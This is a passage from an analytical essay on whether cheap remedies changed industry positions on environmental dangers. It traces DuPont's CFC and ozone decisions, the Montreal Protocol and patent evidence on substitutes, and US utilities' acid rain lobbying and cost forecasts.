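The companies that filled spray cans could give up CFCs more easily than DuPont could, because they could switch to cheaper propellants. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes the technical barriers to replacing CFCs in aerosols as low. In 1975 Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont had no substitute ready to sell them. It had a less harmful propellant in mind, but a spokesman complained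 that the government's timetable gave the company no time to bring out a replacement.

Johnson Wax had a cheap alternative and gave up CFCs first, which fits the idea that cost matters. But this doesn't show that its managers found the theory of ozone depletion more convincing than DuPont's did, since customers were turning against CFC sprays and switching cost little.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions, according to the Clinton White House, and the ban on non-essential CFC sprays followed in 1978. The lost sales left American producers with more factories than they needed, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s DuPont had much less profit to lose by giving up CFCs. European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe put the American producers' loss at about 20%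 of the world market. DuPont had been in the position of firm A in the last row of the table, and it later insisted that any new limits apply worldwide.

### An alliance against regulation, 1980 to 1985

In 1979 DuPont was still telling the public that nobody had detected ozone depletion. This was accurate, but forecasts were getting worse. After a National Academy report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules on CFCs from sprays to other uses, and eventually to ban the chemicals. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to fight the proposal.

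DuPont didn't oppose every environmental law. In the same year it broke with the rest of the chemical industry and backed a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned toxic waste sites. In 1976 Shapiro had sent Richard Heckert, a senior executive, to help Congress and EPA draft a law on testing new chemicals. Shapiro said later that the law was a lot better than it would have been if the industry had simply fought it.

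Between 1975 and 1980, DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes, according to Falkner. It found several chemicals that might replace CFCs in some uses, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all were too toxic or too costly. National Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 then cut the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulations. DuPont stopped paying for the research. Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes could never have competed with CFCs because they cost more.

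Heckert gave a different account in an oral history, *Richard E. Heckert* (Heckert and Bohning, 1994), saying that DuPont had been working on alternatives throughout the period. Falkner writes that DuPont decided in 1986 to revive its programme, which supports Maxwell and Briscoe's version. The company had ended the research when both the predicted harm and the chance of a new law were falling, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. But the decision suggests that DuPont saw no market for a more expensive chemical unless a law removed the cheap one.

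### The change of position in 1986

British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Nobody had predicted it, and for the next two years scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process caused it. CFC production had meanwhile returned to its mid-1970s level, because demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of American aerosol sprays.

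In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence in light of this growth. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, and found that growing production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Their internal assessment recommended limiting production to its existing level, and senior managers agreed. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

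DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a new policy before publishing its own in September. In a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its CFC division, the company said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but that high, sustained growth would deplete the ozone layer. Scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades, so DuPont concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported a UN treaty to do so. It also said that it could produce substitutes in volume within about five years if given the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

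DuPont was now arguing for limits on the basis of uncertainty, which had been its reason for waiting in the 1970s. In its statement, the company attributed the change to the renewed growth in production and to how long the research was taking. Both reasons are sensible, and the first matches the internal review. The company didn't mention the Antarctic hole in the statement, and cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. But according to a newsletter Montague wrote that December, a company spokesman gave the hole as one of the reasons for the new position.

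DuPont also had a commercial reason to support regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of CFCs, more than EPA's experts estimated. By then, CFCs were commodities that DuPont had to sell to large customers at a discount. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could make them, and those companies could expect higher margins. Once a law forced customers to switch, they could afford the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

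DuPont's European competitors feared that the company had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted limits on CFCs only if the limits left room for some growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. There is little sign that DuPont had made a breakthrough. It said in 1986 that substitutes were about five years away, and it gave the same estimate in 1988.

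DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while EPA wanted ten. DuPont also made its support for a treaty conditional on assurances that the rules would not favour European producers. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it while continuing to say that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction, so its lobbying position had moved further than its stated belief.

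### March 1988

Scientists flying through the Antarctic ozone hole in the autumn of 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine was the main cause. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute. Heckert, by then chairman, refused in a letter dated 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any ozone change. The letter was already out of date about Antarctica, but nobody had yet published good evidence of ozone loss elsewhere.

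The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened to review the measurements, reported on 15 March that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by as much as 6% in winter. Existing models had predicted such losses only in the distant future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed told the head of the CFC division that restoring the ozone layer would require ending nearly all production. Senior managers accepted the advice within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

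McFarland presumably knew where the panel was heading when Heckert signed his letter, but there is no evidence that he had told Heckert. If he hadn't, the letter may have been sincere. It may also have been an attempt to put off the question for as long as possible.

DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs before it had a cheap replacement ready. Substitutes for the main uses in refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, published that week. The most promising, HFC-134a, had yet to pass its safety tests, and another chemical, meant to replace a CFC solvent used in electronics, had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. The announcement set no date for ending production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. By August DuPont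 was aiming to eliminate the two most widely used CFCs by 2000, a goal that The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* described as far more ambitious than the treaty's. Two other American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had said they would also leave the business but had given no dates.

### Science, profit or fear of the law

DuPont said it had followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, and Heckert said the company had acted three days after receiving the definitive study. The timing supports this explanation, because the evidence on ozone changed a great deal between 4 and 24 March, while the prospects for selling substitutes cannot have changed much.

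*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded both the American government and DuPont, and that this changed the situation for every other government and company. DuPont's policy changes in 1986 and 1988 fit this argument well, since both followed advice from Steed and McFarland.

The science can't be the whole explanation, because the 1985 report that the DuPont review drew on was public, and neither ICI nor Atochem came out in favour of limits in 1986. Those companies also had more to lose, since they were still selling CFCs for spray cans, and their governments were not threatening to ban CFCs. The comparison suggests that a company's circumstances affected how it responded to the evidence, but we can't use it to separate the effect of expected profits from that of the threat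 of a ban.

There is good evidence that DuPont expected to profit. *Du Pont* quotes Glas as saying that with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide each year and 70% of that about to be "regulated out of existence", there was "tremendous market potential". Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, thought the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents had played no part. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the company had effectively chosen its future in 1986 and that the 1988 announcement only sped things up.

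But expected profit doesn't explain why the change came in 1986. DuPont already knew in 1980 which chemicals might replace CFCs. They were more expensive than CFCs then too, and EPA was proposing the kind of ban that would have created a market for them. DuPont fought the ban and then stopped the research. In 1986, by contrast, governments were negotiating a worldwide limit that would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, and doing nothing no longer looked like an option.

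The threat of American regulation was real in 1986 and 1987, although the government was divided over it. In comments on EPA's plans held by the Reagan Library (2024), officials objected that acting alone had failed in the 1970s and could seriously harm American industry. They also asked whether EPA would relax its rules if the treaty was weaker. When Senator John Chafee asked the chief American negotiator in May 1987 whether his bills were helping to get a strong treaty, the negotiator said they were. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont preferred an international agreement to stricter rules at home. Like firm A when its own government is about to act alone, a company in DuPont's position could have supported the treaty without expecting to gain from it.

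Fear of regulation explains the events of 1988 less well. The rule EPA proposed in December 1987 only copied the cuts agreed in Montreal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The agency first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported, six months after DuPont announced its own. DuPont's managers did expect the panel's findings to bring tighter rules, so they may have been acting in anticipation. They also wanted credit for moving first. The company's head of external affairs argued that if DuPont held back, another producer would make the announcement.

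DuPont probably wanted a treaty in 1986 because of the threat of American rules and the prospect of a worldwide market, and probably went beyond the treaty in 1988 because of new evidence. The substitutes made both steps much easier, but the evidence that they changed anyone's mind about ozone is weak. DuPont's scientists became more worried because CFC production was growing and ozone was disappearing, and the substitutes had not become any cheaper in the meantime. Patent records help to answer the separate question of whether the prospect of a treaty brought the substitutes to market.

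A profitable decision need not be cynical. According to Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, when Glas told his family about the phase-out, his children said it was fantastic. Glas, who also spoke of tremendous market potential, told *The New York Times* that he knew he was doing something important and that "it felt good".

### The defence of HCFCs

DuPont's next dispute is a further test because this time the evidence counted against its substitutes. The company planned to meet up to 40% of the future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. DuPont might accept early limits on HCFCs if it had simply become more cautious about ozone, but it would resist them if it was protecting its new market.

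DuPont resisted limits on HCFCs. In January 1990 one of its executives told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs in all their uses. The company also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit producers could make as supplies became scarce. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most harmful HCFCs, but insisted that it still needed others, including one with less than 2% of the ozone-depleting power of a common CFC.

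DuPont had a serious environmental argument for its position on HCFCs. If Congress banned them too soon, companies might keep using CFCs for longer, and more chlorine would reach the stratosphere. A manager who cared only about ozone could have agreed, so the position doesn't prove that DuPont was insincere.

Its competitor ICI reached a different view. ICI had doubted the science for longer than DuPont, but it chose to move quickly to HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and told its customers and the British government that an early switch was feasible. According to Falkner, European governments then became the main advocates of an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, except in France, where Atochem had invested in HCFCs as DuPont had. Italy doesn't fit this pattern as well, because Montedison had made the same choice as Atochem and Falkner doesn't list Italy as an exception. Still,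 ICI had been slower than DuPont to accept the danger and was now arguing for the more protective option, which also threatened its business less.

DuPont treated the two kinds of chemical very differently. In 1991, after receiving new measurements of ozone over the Arctic, its executives urged EPA to end CFCs sooner. That October, DuPont moved its own deadline up to 1996, citing UN findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). The new deadline covered products that DuPont had already decided to give up. In an advertisement the following April, DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the United States and other developed countries.

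## Ozone: whether substitutes came before the treaty or because of it

According to a common account, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs were ready when governments negotiated it. *The New York Times* wrote in 2002 that the substitutes had been "readily available". In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that American industry's position began to shift in 1986, "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". If so, cheaper substitutes changed what the industry lobbied for. But if companies developed the substitutes because of the treaty, the substitutes' low cost can't explain why companies accepted the treaty.

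Some accounts are consistent with substitutes coming either before the treaty or because of it. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) credits "available or likely substitutes", but a company that expects to be able to develop a substitute may not do so unless a law creates a market for it. Sunstein himself calls the reasons for the industry's shift unclear. He suggests that DuPont and other American producers were keener to develop substitutes because they expected to sell them worldwide, which would make the treaty a cause of the substitutes.

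The treaty looked cheap for the United States as a whole. EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A government could act on such figures, but a company making CFCs would not collect the value of the cancers avoided. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, doubts that even the government based its position on these estimates, and credits a coalition of scientists and officials. He adds that substitutes soon appeared and that countries beat the treaty's targets within years. That would be true whether companies already had the substitutes or developed them quickly under pressure.

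### Why a popular treaty looks like a cheap one

Economic theory also supports the idea that the Montreal Protocol was cheap. Barrett (1994) argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would have done separately. No court can make a country join, so the members have to punish outsiders themselves. If they do this by no longer cutting pollution, they hurt themselves too.

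*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows the difficulty with a simple model. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 100 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 10. No country will cut alone. If 11 countries all cut, each receives 110 and comes out 10 ahead. If one drops out, the other ten only break even, so they lose nothing by stopping too. Their threat to stop is therefore believable, which keeps all 11 in.

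With 20 countries, each would come out 100 ahead. But if one dropped out, the other 19 would still be 90 ahead, so they would keep cutting, and the country that left would gain 190 without making any cut. The treaty therefore fails, even though there is much more to gain from it. For a treaty of 200 countries to hold, the benefit from each cut would have to be as low as about 0.5 per country, and each member would spend 100 to end up 0.5 ahead.

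If the cost of a cut fell below 10, every country would make the cut without a treaty. By EPA's figures, the United States was in this position, and nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Economists therefore came to treat the protocol as the standard example of a treaty that succeeded because complying was cheap.

Barrett also gives reasons why the treaty's design could have mattered. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries that stay out. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that this threat was believable because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he calls the cost of replacing CFCs modest, but notes that companies have a reason to look for substitutes once they know that finding them will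 lead to further phase-outs. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and rejected the view that the treaty merely wrote down what countries would have done anyway.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the treaty had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. He cited articles in *The New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine as evidence.

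### Counting patents and papers

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, by the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025), was the first quantitative test of whether the treaty led to the research. The figures below come from her manuscript of 18 June 2023, which the journal accepted three days later.

Chemists already knew roughly where to look for substitutes. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms per molecule. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The earliest patents on such compounds typically date from the 1930s. For most of them, the remaining questions were how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, and how to adapt the equipment that used CFCs.

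Dugoua chose 14 of these molecules, 12 from a December 1988 scientific report on the likely substitutes and two from histories of the ozone dispute. She searched American patents and Elsevier's scientific journals for every name each molecule went by (HCFC-22 alone has 40). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, and sorted the patents by application year. The yearly counts were low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. Patents on HFC-134a, which became a leading refrigerant, rose from about one a year to about 30.

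Chemical research of all kinds might have been growing in those years, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. These chemicals have many industrial uses but are unrelated to the ozone layer. She started with 171 of them, dropped those with far higher patent or article counts than the substitutes, and picked the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty.

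Her main method, called difference-in-differences, takes the rise in patents on the substitutes after 1987 and subtracts the rise in patents on the comparison chemicals. A general boom in chemistry would raise both and cancel out. The average substitute had 5.4 patents a year before the treaty, and she estimates that the treaty added about 21 a year, a rise of nearly 400%. For articles, she estimates that it added nearly 13 a year to an average of 2.2, a rise of 576%, although her introduction gives 500%.

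This method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes, so Dugoua also treated the 14 substitutes as a single molecule and counted each document once. She compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted average of pollutants with the weights chosen so that it resembled the substitutes up to 1985. The treaty's estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two after 1987. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, she repeated the analysis on each pollutant in turn, as if the treaty had applied to it.

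| Method | Rise in patents | Significant from | Rise in articles | Significant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | about 400% | 1989 | 500–576% | 1990 |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | 1989 | about 180% | 1992 |

Research rose sharply under all the methods, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Patenting may have slightly more than doubled, or it may have risen fivefold. Either increase would be unlikely if the substitutes had already been fully developed in 1987.

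The choice of molecules could exaggerate the rise. Most of the list came from a report published more than a year after the treaty, when companies had already chosen their preferred substitutes. The list would leave out any chemicals they had studied in the 1970s and dropped, so some of the earlier research would not be counted.

It's also difficult to separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. The estimates include the effects of the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and of the national laws that followed. They may also include the effect of evidence published in March 1988 that CFCs were destroying ozone, since that evidence would have affected research on the substitutes but not on benzene. To check whether alarmed consumers could explain the increase in patents, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as cleaning precision parts. Patents on almost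 all of them also rose sharply, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. But companies may still have taken the 1988 evidence as a sign that the rules would become stricter.

### Whether companies were hiding their inventions

Flat patent counts before 1987 would prove little if companies had been keeping their discoveries secret, as European governments and DuPont's competitors suspected at the time.

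Dugoua reasons that if companies had been keeping finished inventions secret, the treaty would have prompted them to apply for patents. Before it was signed, a company might have seen little point in patenting a hidden process. Afterwards there was a large market to win, several competitors were working on the same molecules, and whoever filed first would own the invention. The applications should therefore have come in a single burst within a few months.

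Patent applications for substitutes rose gradually, not in a burst, over the two years after the treaty was signed in September 1987. The rise was similar at companies that had patented substitutes before and at companies that had not. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% were new to the field. These newcomers filed 43% of the patents, and those patents can't have come from a decade of secret work by DuPont.

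DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, are a partial exception. Within weeks of the treaty, they applied for a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so both probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their patents, including most of the heavily cited ones, came from 1989 or later. The test would also miss manufacturing know-how that a company kept secret instead of patenting. Dugoua thinks keeping secrets was difficult with CFC substitutes, because producers had to try them out with customers, such as the electronics firms that used CFCs for cleaning.

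### What was cheap from the start

The common story is partly right, because some ways of cutting CFC use were cheap before the treaty was signed. This was true of spray cans, and other users could also save a good deal of CFC by recycling it or wasting less. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, and in 1988 American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging, although its toxicity ruled it out for many other uses. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was much harder, and a complete phase-out there needed new chemicals.

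The first cuts in CFCs therefore cost little, but the cost of further cuts rose steeply, and nobody knew how high it would go. The 1987 treaty required a cut of only 50%. Dugoua calls this modest and suggests that it reflected what the industry thought it could manage in the time allowed, given enough research. In 1990, when the research was well under way, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

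She uses this sequence to amend Barrett's theory, in which the cost of cutting pollution stays fixed. If each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper, a weak treaty that countries can enforce may lead to a strong one that they would have refused at the outset. This would explain how the Montreal Protocol could be cheap enough for countries to sign in 1987 and still produce cuts they would not have made by themselves.

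### Which cost mattered in 1986

Patents don't show what managers expected a substitute to cost. The best evidence on that is DuPont's 1986 statement that substitutes were about five years away, given the right incentives. So when DuPont changed its position, it had no cheap substitute to sell, but it had some confidence that it could make an expensive one and that a worldwide rule would oblige customers to buy it.

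Patents also lag behind the research that leads to them. Dugoua cites an estimate that patents on energy-saving technology follow a change in energy prices by 3.7 years on average. With a similar delay, some of the 1989 patents would have come from work that began in 1985 or 1986, before the treaty. DuPont revived its research in 1986, but governments were already negotiating by then, so the company could have been responding to the expected rule.

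This makes ozone a poor example of a cheap remedy changing an industry's mind. DuPont changed its position in 1986 and again in 1988, both times before the increase in patents became significant. By 1995 substitutes were affordable and the industry was cooperative, so someone looking back might easily have assumed that the substitutes came first. The expected cost of complying with a rule that bound everyone may well have influenced DuPont's lobbying, but the low cost that companies eventually achieved came too late to influence it.

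Falling costs could have had more influence between 1987 and 1990, when the European producers changed their position. By 1990 the European Community wanted a complete end to CFCs, and the once sceptical ICI saw commercial opportunities in the substitutes, according to a study that Sunstein quotes. This timing is consistent with cheaper substitutes having persuaded ICI, but the strongest evidence yet that CFCs destroy ozone also appeared in those years, and the new treaty was already shrinking ICI's market for CFCs.

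## Acid rain: what utilities said before and after cutting sulphur proved cheap

Acid rain is a better test than ozone of whether a cheap remedy changes what an industry says about a danger. Low-sulphur coal became steadily cheaper for many American electricity companies during the 1980s, giving them a cheap remedy years before a 1990 law made them cut their emissions. DuPont had no cheap replacement for CFCs when it changed its position on ozone.

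### Three ways to cut sulphur

A coal plant could install a scrubber, which sprays crushed limestone and water into the exhaust gas. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide and leaves a sludge, which the plant has to bury or turn into gypsum. Geffen and Marcus (1996), in *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation in the Electric Utility Industry*, report that scrubbers usually removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. By their figures, fitting one to an existing 500-megawatt plant that burned high-sulphur coal cost roughly $66 million to $86 million, and running it used about 1.5% of the plant's output.

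A plant could also burn coal with less sulphur. The low-sulphur coal that was cheapest to mine came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. In 1993 the bituminous coal that utilities bought, most of it from the East and Midwest, averaged 1.42 pounds of sulphur per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, while the softer western coal averaged 0.47 pounds. Sulphur doubles in weight when it burns to sulphur dioxide, so the bituminous coal gave off up to 2.8 pounds of the gas and the western coal up to 0.9. The first phase of the 1990 law was based on a rate of 2.5 pounds, which a plant could easily meet with western coal. But that coal was wet, gave less heat and left troublesome ash. The US Energy Information Administration's survey *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies* (1994) put the cost of adapting a plant to burn it at $25 to $119 per kilowatt, or about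 $12 million to $60 million for 500 megawatts.

The main obstacle had been the price of moving coal halfway across the country. The federal government set railway freight rates until two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let the railways set their own. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that the average rate for carrying Powder River coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants could then save money by switching to that coal, even without an acid rain law.

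The 1990 law added the option of buying permits. From 1995 the government gave the dirtiest plants a fixed number of permits a year, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide, which they could sell or save. From 2000 the system covered nearly all plants burning fossil fuels. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 by changing its coal, while another would spend $400 a ton on a scrubber. If permits cost $200, the first plant can make extra cuts and sell its spare permits to the second. The first then earns $100 a ton and the second saves $200. Cheap western coal could therefore lower costs even for a utility that couldn't use it. The permit price is also roughly the cost of removing the last ton, so we can use it to check earlier forecasts.

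### Which regions stood to lose

How power plants cut sulphur mattered a great deal to coal miners. A plant with a scrubber could keep buying high-sulphur coal from the Midwest and Appalachia, while one that switched fuels would buy elsewhere. Resources' *Breaking the deadlock on acid rain control* describes whether to require scrubbers as one of the most contentious questions in the debate.

A 1977 law had in effect required scrubbers on all new coal plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, count among the winners high-sulphur coal mines and Midwestern utilities, whose old plants were mostly exempt. The losers were fast-growing western states, which had to install scrubbers even though their coal was already low in sulphur.

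The regions divided in a similar way over acid rain. In the 1980s, states that produced high-sulphur coal generally opposed new controls. Western and Northeastern legislators proposed many bills, but their states opposed further scrubbing requirements and a national electricity tax to help the Midwest pay. Some of the Western support may have been strategic, of the kind described in the DuPont case, since most of the costs would have fallen on the Midwest. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Senate leader, blocked the bills in his chamber. His state's power plants emitted about 1,030 pounds of sulphur dioxide per resident each year, compared with half a pound in California. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan blocked them mainly because he feared that any new clean air bill would tighten the rules for cars.

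The deadlock ended after George Bush won the presidency in 1988 on a promise to protect the environment and George Mitchell of Maine, who strongly favoured acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate leader. The federal government had spent about $600 million on acid rain research by the end of 1990, but Joskow and Schmalensee see no visible effect of it on that year's debates. Expected cost did have an effect. Officials set the target near the point where they thought further cuts would become much more expensive, and Bush threatened to veto a Senate committee's version unless it became cheaper. (Schmalensee helped to prepare the administration's proposals, so he is partly describing his own work.)

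### What the industry said about the science

On 3 February 1982 the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association for investor-owned utilities, placed an advertisement about acid rain in the *Washington Post*. According to a short description by bleu255, *1982 Edison Electric Institute advertisement Washington Post*, the advertisement suggested that the causes of acid rain were still unclear and that sensible legislation would need more facts. Readers could order a free booklet by Alan Katzenstein, who later wrote a similar one on second-hand smoke for the tobacco industry.

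Scientists already had good evidence that sulphur from burning coal and oil made rain acidic and that the wind carried it between countries. *A chronology of global air quality* traces this evidence to European monitoring that began in 1955, and calls the case Svante Odén built on it in the 1960s persuasive. Scientists found it harder to say how much a given lake or forest would recover if power plants cut their emissions. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus 1991), a study of European acid rain policy, calls the evidence in 1982 inconclusive or at least debatable.

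Some of the industry's doubts had a scientific basis. Utilities paid for a large research programme through the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). One of its studies, completed in 1986, found that some lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains were much more acidic than others under similar rain, because deep soils around the less acidic lakes neutralised acid before it reached the water. A utility scientist could correctly say that rain alone did not determine how acidic a lake became. But the same finding meant that acid rain was a serious threat to lakes surrounded by thin soils. Some people outside the utilities shared such doubts. Kulp's *Acid Rain*, an article in a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, presented the federal programme's results as reassuring.

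Schmalensee and Stavins report that the 1990 programme did relatively little for lakes and forests, mostly because they recover from acid much more slowly than people had thought. The programme's estimated benefits are still $59 billion to $116 billion a year, and more than 95% of that comes from better human health, which neither side had expected. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in, and most of the evidence of their harm appeared after the law had passed. A utility executive who thought in 1985 that cutting sulphur would do little for fish had a defensible view, but was badly wrong about the overall danger.

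We have very little evidence of what utility executives privately thought about acid rain, and no set of internal utility documents like ExxonMobil's on climate change. We can show that EEI stressed uncertainty in public, but not whether its members were more certain in private.

### What the industry said about cost

By 1989 the industry was arguing about cost. That September, Edward Addison, the president of Southern Company, a large utility, told a House subcommittee on EEI's behalf that the acid rain provisions could cost customers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion a year in the following decade. He said electricity prices in ten coal-burning states would rise by 5.5% to 13.1% by 2009, and that even this would "underestimate the rate shock". *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, an article by Weiss and Kong for the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, quotes the testimony.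 Weiss and Kong were looking for failed cost forecasts, so their quotations don't show whether Addison also disputed the science.

| | Forecast before the law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price per ton | $1,000–1,500 (utilities); $750 (EPA) | Under $250 until 2003; over $1,200 at the 2005 peak; $70 in 2009 |
| Cost of the programme per year | $5.5 billion, then $7.1 billion (EEI) | $0.5–2 billion |
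| Electricity prices in ten coal states | Up 5.5–13.1% by 2009 (EEI) | Down 35% by 2006, after inflation |

The permit forecasts come from *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009), a fact sheet that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published while Congress was considering a climate bill. It leaves out the 2005 peak in permit prices. Prices rose that year largely because the government announced a much stricter sulphur rule and because hurricanes and damaged railway tracks disrupted fuel supplies, so the peak doesn't show that the original forecast was right. The fall in electricity prices is also weak evidence, since many things besides sulphur controls affect those prices.

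EPA also expected permits to cost at least three times what they did, so a forecast could be far too high without being dishonest. But Moore, a former Republican counsel to the Senate's environment committee, points out in a critical review, *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, that actual costs matched some analyses from the late 1980s, so utilities could have found lower estimates if they had wanted them.

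Some utilities acted as if they believed the high forecasts. Illinois Power began building scrubbers at its Baldwin plant, then stopped and announced it would buy permits instead. A company that privately expected cheap permits would have had little reason to start building. It may also have wanted to keep local mines in business, since Illinois produces high-sulphur coal and the law rewarded scrubbers. EIA found in 1994 that utilities were planning fewer scrubbers than before, that permits were cheaper than many had expected, and that several companies were paying nothing extra for low-sulphur coal.

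| Main method of compliance, 1995–99 | Planned in 1994, share of units | Used, share of units | Share of the reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching or blending coal | 62% | 52% | 59% |
| Obtaining permits | 15% | 32% | 9% |
| Scrubbers | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Retirement, earlier controls and other methods | about 13% | 6% | 4% |

The second and third columns of figures come from a later EIA survey that Schmalensee and Stavins cite. In that survey, the units that obtained permits also switched to cleaner coal. Western coal was only part of the reason compliance was cheap. Utilities planned to get two thirds of their new low-sulphur coal from central Appalachia and the rest from the Powder River Basin in the West.

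### Utilities that already had cheap coal

Sulphur emissions from the plants that the law would later cover were already falling between 1985 and 1993, mainly because the plants were burning more Powder River coal. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the cuts in the programme's early years to railway deregulation and the rest to the programme itself. For some utilities, therefore, cutting sulphur cost nothing or even saved money before the law took effect. If a cheap remedy makes companies more willing to accept that a danger is real, these utilities should have accepted the science sooner than others, or at least lobbied less against controls.

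There is little evidence either way. Utilities often spoke through the Edison Electric Institute, which took a single position for companies with very different costs. Joskow and Schmalensee analyse the politics by state, and a state's politicians had to consider miners as well as power companies. A utility in Illinois might have been glad to buy coal from Wyoming while its senators fought to keep the local mines open. To settle the question, someone would have to compare each company's testimony with the price it paid for western coal.

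EEI itself did not soften its lobbying as the coal got cheaper. In 1989, after ten years of falling rail rates, it was still predicting a disaster for customers. This is evidence against the idea that an industry changes its position as soon as a cheap remedy exists. *Expected* cost could still matter, though, because most utilities, like EPA, seem not to have realised how cheap compliance would be.

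Price regulation also weakened the link between cost and belief. In 1990 utilities were monopolies whose prices regulators set to cover their costs, so customers would normally have paid for a scrubber. Owners would therefore have had little to gain when cutting sulphur became cheaper. Addison's warnings were about customers' bills, although a company might still have worried that regulators wouldn't let it pass on the full cost.

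### Later sulphur rules and climate change

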